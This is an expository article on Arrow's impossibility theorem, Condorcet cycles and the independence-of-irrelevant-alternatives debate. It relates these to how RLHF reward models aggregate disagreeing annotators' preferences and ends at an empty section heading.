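# Arrow's impossibility theorem, its quantitative versions, and the aggregation of human preferences in AI alignment

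## Combining rankings, and why training AI on human feedback does it

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options fails at least one of a short list of modest conditions. It is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective preference or decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951. Starting in the early 2000s, mathematicians added quantitative versions, which measure how often a method must fail. More recently, AI researchers have taken an interest in the theorem because companies train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree.

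The *alternatives* are the options being compared, such as candidates, policies, or a chatbot's possible replies to the same message. The *voters* are the people whose preferences count. Each voter has a *ranking*, an order of the alternatives from best to worst. Arrow allowed ties, but the examples here leave them out. A ranking is *transitive*, which means that a voter who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. It records only the order of the alternatives, not how strongly the voter prefers one to another.

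A *profile* is the full list of rankings, one for each voter, and an *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every possible profile into a group preference or a group choice. It has to cover every profile because people normally settle on a rule before they know how the votes will fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that a rule is the mapping from votes to outcomes, so two counting procedures that always give the same result are the same rule. There are still a great many rules. Three alternatives allow six rankings, so three voters can produce 216 profiles, and there are 6^216 rules that assign one of the six rankings to each profile, roughly a 1 followed by 168 zeros.

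In the standard terminology, given in the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, a *social welfare function* ranks all the alternatives and a *social choice function* picks one. An election for mayor needs only a social choice function, but Arrow's theorem is about social welfare functions.

### Condorcet's example

With two alternatives, majority voting works well. The trouble starts with three, as the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785. In his example, which Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, sets out in modern notation, three voters rank three alternatives:

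- Voter 1: a over b over c
- Voter 2: c over a over b
- Voter 3: b over c over a

Suppose the group takes the alternatives two at a time and lets the majority decide each pair.

| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | a | b | a, by 2 to 1 |
| b or c | b | c | b | b, by 2 to 1 |
| c or a | a | c | c | c, by 2 to 1 |

The group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so its preferences are not transitive even though every voter's are. No alternative is a *Condorcet winner*, one that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same other one. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order decides the outcome. If a meets b first and the winner meets c, then c wins. If b meets c first, a wins, and if c meets a first, b wins.

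Many other rules never produce a cycle, but they can pick different winners from the same rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules return three different winners. Four voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks another alternative below it, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majorities. These form a cycle, so the rule discards the weakest of them, A's one-vote win over B, and B wins.

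### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

These results bear on AI because of how developers shape a language model after its initial training to predict text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

The developer begins by collecting comparisons. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses, and engineers often split these rankings into pairs.

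Next, the developer fits a *reward model*, a learned function r that gives each response a single number. The link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Fitting works backwards from the recorded choices to the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 80% of annotators chose y over y′ and nothing else constrained the fit, the gap would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

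Finally, the developer trains the language model to score well. Its *policy* π is the probability distribution over responses that it follows for each prompt. In the standard formulation, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this step and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has drifted from it. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the ideal solution, each response's old probability gets multiplied by e^(βr), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. This matters more than it may seem to. Take the two responses on which annotators split 80 to 20, and suppose the original model was equally likely to give either. With β at 1 the trained model favours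 the popular one by 4 to 1, as the annotators did. With β at 5 it favours it by 4^5, or 1,024, to 1, and the minority's answer has all but vanished.

Variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback still pool people's preferences. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Constitutional AI has a model judge responses against written principles, but Conitzer and colleagues observe that someone must still decide who has a say in those principles.

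### Error and disagreement

RLHF methods assume that annotators' choices reflect a true reward function, apart from some noise. This is reasonable for many prompts. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem and only one response is correct, an annotator who picks the other has made a mistake. Fitting a reward function is then *estimation*, because the developer is inferring one quantity from many noisy measurements.

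Condorcet also analyzed this case in the same 1785 work. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability, greater than one half. The majority is then more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows, so more annotators give a better answer. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 about 98%.

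*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one, to the effect that healing takes time. Neither group has misread anything. Hiring more annotators would measure the split between the groups more precisely, but it would not identify a correct reply, because there isn't one. Once a developer fits one reward to both groups, that reward determines how much each group's wishes count. At that point, Halpern and colleagues write, reward modeling "becomes a form of preference aggregation". The annotators are the voters, the candidate replies are the alternatives, and the fitting procedure is part of an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

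Condorcet's cycle can also occur among annotators. Call the religious reply a and the secular reply b, and add a third, c, which lists practical things to do in the first week. A devout annotator might rank them a, b, c. Another, who wants practical help most but prefers prayer to general reassurance, might rank them c, a, b. A third, who likes the secular reply best and the religious one least, might rank them b, c, a. If annotators divide equally among these three rankings, two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, because a's reward would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's. When every pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward, so it predicts an even split on pairs where annotators divide two to one.

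Error and disagreement are hard to separate because they can produce identical data. Suppose 60% of the choices favour y over y′. Everyone might prefer y but choose wrongly 40% of the time, or 60% of annotators might firmly prefer y and the other 40% firmly prefer y′. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap in both cases, about 0.41. Asking each person twice would distinguish the cases, because annotators would contradict themselves 48% of the time in the first (if their errors are independent) and never in the second.

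Few datasets allow that kind of check. Only one annotator judged each prompt in Anthropic's early public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons and in PRISM, which drew on 1,500 people in 75 countries. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) criticizes the major public preference datasets for either using one annotator per prompt or merging several people's labels into one consensus label. Either way, the training data doesn't show whether people disagreed about a prompt.

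Where several people did judge the same pair, they often disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Excluding ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, more than 75% involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In one example, a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word response or a 53-word one was better. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. The researchers did the sorting themselves on fairly small samples, and they agreed with each other only moderately. A preference for short answers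 is far from a clash of values, but it is still a real preference rather than a mistake.

People disagree more deeply when the responses they compare reflect different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, offering them different replies to everyday prompts. Some replies leaned towards traditional or secular values, and others towards security or self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned each way. The researchers generated the replies with language models and curated them by hand to bring out these differences, so the survey shows that the disagreement exists, but not how often it would appear in ordinary use. They also found that when a language model generates four candidate replies in the usual way, in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four reflects traditional values, or none reflects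 security, so people cannot express a preference for a reply that does.

There is also evidence that annotators are simply unreliable. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Similar prompts are not identical, so some of those shifts may have had good reasons, but it would be rash to read every disagreement between annotators as a conflict of values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) is probably right to place labelling tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. Arithmetic is near the objective end, and questions about grief are near the subjective end. Arrow's theorem doesn't help with objective tasks, where the problem is to find the truth, but it matters more as prompts become more subjective.

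Developers sometimes aggregate preferences openly, with the voters, the profile and the rule all visible. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project on contested prompts, 982 people ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The researchers ordered the responses by their average position among the people who had ranked them. This gives the same order as the Borda count, and on Condorcet's profile it produces a three-way tie, since each alternative comes first once, second once and third once. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports the earlier survey, acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

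Rankings can be combined by averaging positions, holding a runoff or counting pairwise majorities. For most of its history, social choice theory studied such rules one at a time. Condorcet, his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and, a century later, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) each examined particular procedures and their faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow instead listed the properties one might want from a rule and asked which of all possible rules would have them. Informally, he asked whether any rule can handle whatever rankings people bring, always return a consistent ranking for the group, and treat their preferences in a few ways that hardly anyone would object to.

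## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Arrow found that the only rules with all of these properties are those that always copy one voter's ranking. Of the 6^216 rules counted earlier for three voters and three alternatives, only three satisfy his conditions, one for each voter whose ranking can be copied.

The theorem is about aggregation rules for a finite number of voters, and it uses four conditions:

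- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile, however the voters happen to rank the alternatives.
- *Transitive outcome*: the group preference is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- *Pareto condition*, or unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the group's preference between a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b.

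*Arrow's theorem.* If there are at least three alternatives and a rule meets all four conditions, then one voter is a dictator, meaning that on every profile the group prefers one alternative to another whenever that voter does.

Many textbooks add "no dictator" as a fifth condition and state that no rule can meet all five. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prefer a third wording: if a rule has an unrestricted domain, satisfies Pareto and IIA, and has no dictator, then some profile makes it produce a cycle. The three versions are logically equivalent, but this one shows the link to Condorcet most clearly, because it extends the cycles of majority voting to every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity and treats each pair of alternatives separately.

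Arrow developed the theorem as a graduate student. He proved it for two people and three alternatives in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), and his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951. Instead of the Pareto condition, he used two others. *Positive association* means that if *a* moves up in some voters' rankings and nothing else changes, a group that preferred *a* to *b* still does. *Non-imposition* means that the group's ranking of any two alternatives depends on what the voters want.

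Positive association, non-imposition and IIA together imply Pareto. By non-imposition, there is some profile on which the group prefers a to b. Suppose a moves to the top of every voter's ranking and the other alternatives stay in order. By positive association, the group still prefers a to b, and now every voter does too. By IIA, the group also prefers a to b on every other profile where all voters do.

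J. H. Blau found fault with Arrow's original statement. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function* (1961), Murakami accepted the criticism but objected that Blau's corrected theorem relied on much stronger assumptions. Arrow restated his conditions in the 1963 second edition of his book, and the version with the Pareto condition has been standard since.

### Why every condition is needed

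If any one of the four conditions is dropped, some rule without a dictator meets the other three.

Pairwise majority voting with an odd number of voters satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. It decides every pair on every profile, respects unanimity, and compares a with b using only the votes on a and b. No voter always wins. But it produces a cycle on Condorcet's profile.

The Borda count fails only on IIA. It ranks alternatives by their scores, and scores can't form a cycle. If everyone prefers a to b, then a gets more points than b from every voter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, so B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, giving A, C, D, B, then B's score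 falls to 6 and A wins, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

A rule that ignores the voters and always ranks a over b over c violates only the Pareto condition. Its result is transitive on every profile, and it satisfies IIA because its ranking never changes. No voter is a dictator, because the rule ranks a over b even when that voter prefers b to a. It violates Pareto because it still ranks a over b when every voter prefers b to a.

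The standard example for unrestricted domain is majority voting among people with *single-peaked* preferences, which means that the alternatives lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from their favourite. The encyclopedia's example is three bears choosing the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. The majority ranking is warm, hot, cold.

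No odd number of such bears can produce a cycle. None of them ranks warm last, so any bear that prefers cold to warm must rank hot last. If a majority prefers cold to warm, the same majority therefore prefers cold to hot, which rules out a cycle from cold to warm to hot and back to cold. The same argument with hot and cold exchanged rules out the opposite cycle. Duncan Black proved the general result, for any number of alternatives, in 1948. The group's ranking matches Baby's here, but Baby is not a dictator as long as the rule also covers profiles in which another bear is in the middle.

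The theorem also requires at least three alternatives. With only two, a cycle is impossible, and majority voting among an odd number of people meets every condition.

### The proof

Two voters are enough to show the idea. Suppose Ann alone decides between a and b, and Ben alone decides between b and c. Ann ranks the alternatives c, a, b, and Ben ranks them b, c, a. The group prefers a to b because Ann does, and b to c because Ben does. By the Pareto condition, it also prefers c to a because they both do, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

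Under most rules no voter decides a pair alone, but the same thing happens if one voter can *sometimes* change the result on one pair and a different voter can sometimes change it on another. The proof below follows the short argument in Mossel's survey, and its main step goes back to a 1980 proof by the economist Salvador Barberà. It assumes that there are no ties in the voters' preferences or the group's.

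*Rankings as signs.* Start with three alternatives and write each voter's ranking as three signs. For voter i, xᵢ is + if the voter prefers a to b and − otherwise. In the same way, yᵢ records whether the voter prefers b to c, and zᵢ whether the voter prefers c to a. The comparisons go round in a circle, so the six rankings look like this:

| Ranking | x (a over b) | y (b over c) | z (c over a) |
|---|---|---|---|
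| a, b, c | + | + | − |
| a, c, b | + | − | − |
| b, a, c | − | + | − |
| b, c, a | − | + | + |
| c, a, b | + | − | + |
| c, b, a | − | − | + |

Three signs can combine in eight ways. The two missing from the table are + + + and − − −, which are the two cycles. So three signs describe a ranking exactly when they are not all the same.

By IIA, the group's choice between a and b depends only on the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), so the group's sign for that pair is f(x) for some function f. Likewise, its sign for b and c is g(y), and its sign for c and a is h(z). The functions f, g and h can all be different. The group has a cycle exactly when f(x), g(y) and h(z) are all equal.

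A voter is *pivotal* for f if, for some choice of everyone else's signs, switching that voter's sign changes the result. Every f that isn't constant has at least one pivotal voter, because you can get from any list of signs to any other by switching one voter at a time, and if no voter were pivotal, the result would never change along the way.

The main step is to show that if one voter is pivotal for f and a different voter is pivotal for g, then some profile produces a cycle. We call these voters 1 and 2 and build the profile as follows.

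1. Fix x₂, …, xₙ so that the result of f depends on x₁. This is possible because voter 1 is pivotal for f.
2. Fix y₁, y₃, …, yₙ so that the result of g depends on y₂. This is possible because voter 2 is pivotal for g.
3. Set z₁ to the opposite of y₁, and for every other voter set zᵢ to the opposite of xᵢ.

Only x₁ and y₂ are still open:

| Voter | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
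| 1 | x₁ (open) | y₁ | −y₁ |
| 2 | x₂ | y₂ (open) | −x₂ |
| 3 | x₃ | y₃ | −x₃ |
| … | … | … | … |
| n | xₙ | yₙ | −xₙ |

Every row already contains a plus and a minus, so every row is a proper ranking whatever the values of x₁ and y₂. The last column is complete, so h(z) is already determined. We can choose x₁ so that f(x) equals h(z), and y₂ so that g(y) does too. The three group signs then agree, so the group's preferences form a cycle. The same construction works for g and h, or for h and f, after renaming the alternatives.

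We can test this on majority voting among three people. Voter 1 is pivotal between a and b when the other two disagree, so we set x₂ = − and x₃ = +. Voter 2 is pivotal between b and c when voters 1 and 3 disagree, so we set y₁ = − and y₃ = +. Step 3 gives z = (+, +, −), which has a majority of pluses, so x₁ and y₂ must both be +. The voters then have Condorcet's three rankings: c, a, b for voter 1; b, c, a for voter 2; and a, b, c for voter 3.

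*Finding the dictator.* Now suppose the rule never produces a cycle. By Pareto, f gives + when every voter has + and − when every voter has −, so f is not constant, and neither are g and h. Each therefore has a pivotal voter. Let voter i be pivotal for f. By the main step, nobody else can be pivotal for g or h, so voter i is the only pivotal voter for both. By the same step, nobody else can be pivotal for f. So f depends only on xᵢ, and by Pareto f(x) = xᵢ. The same holds for g and h, so the group's ranking is always voter i's.

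*More than three alternatives.* The argument for three alternatives applies to any three, because voters can rank all the others below them and, by IIA, the others don't affect how the three are ranked. So the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} have the same dictator, as do {b, c} and {c, d}. The disjoint pairs {a, b} and {c, d} therefore share a dictator too. The same voter decides every pair, which completes the proof.

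The theorem also holds when voters and the group may be indifferent between alternatives. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a simple procedure for finding a profile on which a non-dictatorial rule fails, and Livson and Prokopenko extend it to rankings with ties by adding a third symbol for indifference. They also prove that some profile gives a cycle through all the alternatives. This is worse than a cycle among only three, which might leave a fourth alternative that the group prefers to all the others.

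### Rules that never cycle but violate Pareto

The proof used the Pareto condition only at the end, so the same method can show which other rules satisfy IIA and never produce cycles. We again consider three alternatives, with a separate function for each pair.

Suppose first that at least two of the functions, say f and g, are not constant. By the main step, both depend only on the same voter i. If h were constant, voter i could create a cycle by choosing xᵢ and yᵢ so that f and g both match h, since every combination of those two signs occurs in some ranking. So h must also depend only on voter i. Each function then either copies or reverses that voter's sign, and all three must do the same thing. For example, if f and g copied while h reversed, the ranking a, b, c would give + + +, which is a cycle. The group therefore either copies voter i's ranking or reverses it.

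Suppose that at least two of the functions are constant. If f is always + and g is always −, then b is always last, and h can be any function, including a majority vote between a and c. If f and g are both always +, the group always prefers a to b and b to c, so h must always be − and the whole ranking is fixed.

*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) extends this to any number of alternatives. Every rule that satisfies IIA and always gives a transitive outcome sorts the alternatives into fixed tiers, and anything in a higher tier beats anything in a lower one however people vote. In a tier of two, any non-constant rule can decide the order. In a tier of three or more, the group's ranking copies or reverses one voter's ranking. Conversely, every rule of this form satisfies IIA and always gives a transitive outcome. With four alternatives, for example, a committee could always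 place a and b above c and d, then order each pair by majority vote.

With three voters, one can count these rules. There are eight possible combinations of votes on a pair, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions for each pair and about 16.8 million ways to choose functions for all three pairs. Only 1,536 of those choices never produce a cycle. Of these, 1,524 fix one alternative at the top or bottom and let the voters influence the order of the other two, six always return the same ranking, and three reverse one voter's ranking. The remaining three copy one voter's ranking, and they are the only ones that satisfy Pareto.

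The Pareto condition is stronger than necessary. If we require only that no comparison is fixed in advance, all the alternatives belong to one tier, and the only rules left are the n that copy a voter's ranking and the n that reverse one. Mossel calls both kinds dictatorships, while Arrow's definition covers only the rules that copy.

Robert Wilson had proved a similar theorem in 1972 for rankings with ties. In the version given in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* (Tanaka, 2003), a rule with an unrestricted domain, IIA and non-imposition must have a dictator or an inverse dictator, unless it treats all alternatives as tied on every profile. Other voters can still affect the result wherever the dictator is indifferent. Wilson did not list all the ways this can happen, so his description of the rules is less complete than Mossel's.

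### Common misreadings

A dictator, in Arrow's sense, is a voter whose preferences agree with the group's on every profile the rule covers. The voter doesn't need to have power over the others or intend to impose anything on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so the group always agrees with him, and he counts as a dictator even though he is following his neighbour. This can happen only because Zelig's habit restricts the possible profiles. With an unrestricted domain, there are profiles on which everyone else disagrees with the dictator about everything, and the group still sides with the dictator.

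Conversely, a very powerful voter may not be a dictator. If a shareholder holds 49 of a company's 101 votes and 52 other people hold one each, she will nearly always get her way. But she isn't a dictator, because the others could unite against her. By Arrow's theorem, weighted majority voting in this company must produce a cycle on some profile, as majority voting with equal votes does.

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces an incoherent group preference, not that such profiles are common. Arrow noted in 1950 that the paradox "need not occur". Mossel (2009) calculates in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that if n voters each pick one of the six rankings of three alternatives at random, a single such profile comes up with probability 6^−n. That is about one in 60 million for ten voters and roughly 1 in 10^78 for a hundred. Arrow's theorem leaves open whether a rule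 with no dictator could fail this rarely, and the quantitative versions of the theorem address that possibility.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Rules that only pick a winner have a separate impossibility theorem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three alternatives can win and no single voter determines the winner, then someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Mossel's survey gives an example using the Borda count. One voter ranks four alternatives a, b, c, d and another ranks them c, a, d, b, so a wins. If the second voter pretends to rank them c, d, b, a, then c wins instead.

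Voters can also give grades instead of rankings. Suppose three people grade two alternatives as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the alternatives by their median grades:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: a | excellent | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| First case: b | poor | good | good | good |
| Second case: a | excellent | good | poor | good |
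| Second case: b | poor | excellent | acceptable | acceptable |

In both cases voter 1 prefers a and the other two prefer b, but b wins the first and a wins the second. A rule that used only the rankings and satisfied IIA would have to produce the same result both times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, with an odd number of voters (at least three) the median rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. The method depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. If one person's "good" might be another's "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

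## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Borda count meets all of Arrow's conditions except IIA, so his theorem is an objection to it only if voting rules should satisfy IIA. Debate about this requirement is needlessly confusing because three different conditions are called IIA.

### Three conditions with one name

Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same alternatives. If every voter ranks a against b the same way in both profiles, the group must do so too, whatever else has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by pairing Condorcet's profile with another one:

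| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Second profile | B, A, C | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Both profiles contain the same alternatives. B has moved in every ranking, but voter 1 still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A. A rule that satisfies IIA must therefore rank A and C the same way in both profiles.

IIA doesn't require a rule to treat different pairs alike. Suppose one proposal transfers money from a rich man to a poor one, and another transfers money from a poor man to a rich one. In each case the man who gains supports the proposal and the man who loses opposes it. IIA allows a rule to approve the first transfer and reject the second.

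Under the second condition, a group that chooses x should still choose x if another alternative becomes unavailable. Slides by the economist Eric Maskin on the Minneapolis Fed's website attribute this version to John Nash rather than Arrow.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a committee computes Borda scores once and always chooses the highest scorer still available. Removing an unchosen alternative then never changes the choice, but the Borda ranking still violates Arrow's IIA. Now suppose the committee instead holds majority votes in a fixed order, a against b and then the winner against c. Each vote depends only on how people rank that pair, as Arrow requires. On Condorcet's profile from the first section, a beats b and then c beats a, so the committee chooses c. If a drops out beforehand, b beats c, so removing an unchosen alternative changes the result.

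Arrow added to the confusion with an example in which a candidate dies after the polls close. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that his formal condition is about what happens when preferences change, but nobody's preferences change in this example. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mixed up two conditions, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

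The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the third condition in 1959. It requires the ratio of the probabilities that a person picks any two options from a list to stay the same whatever else is on the list. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to lists of more than two options satisfies this condition. In that model, the probability of choosing y from a list is e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^r over everything on the list. When we divide the probability of y by that of y′, the sum cancels and leaves e^(r(y) − r(y′)), which doesn't depend on any other option.

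People often violate Luce's condition. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population with equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers. Offered the words "dog" and "cat", half choose each. If "feline" is added, the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", which mean the same to them, so "dog" keeps its half and the other two get a quarter each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. A model that gives all three words equal rewards predicts a third for each, so it wrongly predicts that adding a synonym for "cat" makes fewer people choose "dog".

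### An example with five voters

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ask five people to rank the colours red, green and blue. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If only red and blue are on offer, blue wins by 3 to 2.

With green included, red gets two Borda points from each of the first two voters and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets two points from each of those three, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red now comes first, though no voter has changed how they rank red against blue.

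This version adds an alternative, while Arrow's condition needs the same alternatives in both profiles. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, connects the two by treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. If the first two voters move green to the bottom, we get two profiles over the same three colours:

| Profile | R | B | G | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
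| Two voters R, G, B; three voters B, R, G | 7 | 6 | 2 | R, B, G |
| Two voters R, B, G; three voters B, R, G | 7 | 8 | 0 | B, R, G |

All five voters rank red against blue the same way in both rows, and the group's preference between them flips. That violates Arrow's IIA.

The two profiles also show that a model can satisfy Luce's condition even though the rule used to fit it violates Arrow's. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the first profile, with every voter comparing every pair once, red's reward is about 0.3 higher than blue's. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% of these voters prefer blue. In the second profile, green never wins a comparison, so its fitted reward falls without limit, and the model correctly predicts that 40% prefer red to blue.

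Within each fitted model, the odds of red against blue stay the same whatever else is on the list, which is all Luce's condition requires. Arrow's condition applies to how the voters' rankings determine the model. The odds of red against blue fell from about 1.36 to 0.67 between the two models because two people moved green in their rankings. The general reason, given by Halpern and colleagues, is that with unlimited data and a separately adjustable reward for every response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores.

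### Arguments for the condition

To compare two of a hundred responses, a rule that satisfies IIA needs only one comparison from each annotator. The Borda count also depends on how many of the other 98 responses each annotator would place between those two, which could take almost 200 comparisons per person to find out.

In 1963 Arrow gave the related argument that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. This supports ignoring those options, but IIA also excludes preferences about available ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, based on the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also rules out considering what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was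 as easy to observe as any other candidate's.

A stronger argument is that the result shouldn't depend on who else happens to be running. Maskin's example is loosely modelled on the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win with 60% of the first places. No voter would have changed their preference between Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank the two the same way in both cases.

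IIA also limits strategic voting. In the example, suppose the two voters who like red best truly rank the colours red, blue, green. Under the Borda count, they can make red win by pretending to prefer green to blue. Under a rule that satisfies IIA, nothing they claim about green can affect how the group ranks red against blue. The political scientist Iain McLean, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, warned that without IIA "you have gross manipulability". Borda knew of the problem and is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval advocates of the Borda count, recommended that voters first swear an oath to tell the truth.

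### What third options can reveal

Maskin's main objection to IIA is that where a voter ranks green is evidence of how strongly they prefer red to blue. Suppose a voter's utilities for their best, middle and worst colours are h, m and l. The utility gap between red and blue is h − l for a voter who ranks R, G, B, h − m for one who ranks R, B, G, and m − l for one who ranks G, R, B. We don't know these utilities for any particular voter, but if we also know nothing in advance that distinguishes the three colours, h, m and l have the same probability distribution for every ranking. The expected gap is then largest when green is in between, though this doesn't tell us which of the other two expected gaps is larger.

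By this reasoning, the two voters probably prefer red to blue more strongly in the first profile than in the second, so a group could reasonably rank red first in one and blue first in the other. But a voter who ranks R, G, B because they detest blue fills in the same ballot as one who only pretends to detest it, so a rule that takes account of the real dislike also rewards the pretence.

The argument also depends on knowing nothing that distinguishes the alternatives. If option G is a light rewording of option R, almost everyone who prefers R to B will also prefer G to B, however weak their preference, so the position of G reveals little about how strongly they prefer R to B. Maskin answers that people adopt a rule before they know which alternatives it will rank. That justifies the inference on average over many uses, but it helps less with a particular list that contains near-duplicates.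 Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates common among responses from language models.

Third options can matter for fairness too. In an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. Whether this holds depends on how each of them ranks the division against a third option, in which the baskets are swapped. A proposed transfer would take an apple and an orange from Bob and give them to Ann. Ann always favours it and Bob always opposes it. A rule that favours envy-free divisions should reject the transfer if only the present division is envy-free, and accept it if only the new one would be. IIA forbids the rule from treating these cases differently, because Ann's and Bob's preferences between the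 two divisions are the same in both.

IIA forces dictatorship when combined with Arrow's other conditions, so any non-dictatorial rule must violate at least one of them. Maskin points out that nearly every rule in use meets the other conditions and very few meet IIA, and he concludes that IIA is the one to relax. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to relax, because people who mind cycles less than they mind spoilers may prefer majority voting.

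### Maskin's weaker condition

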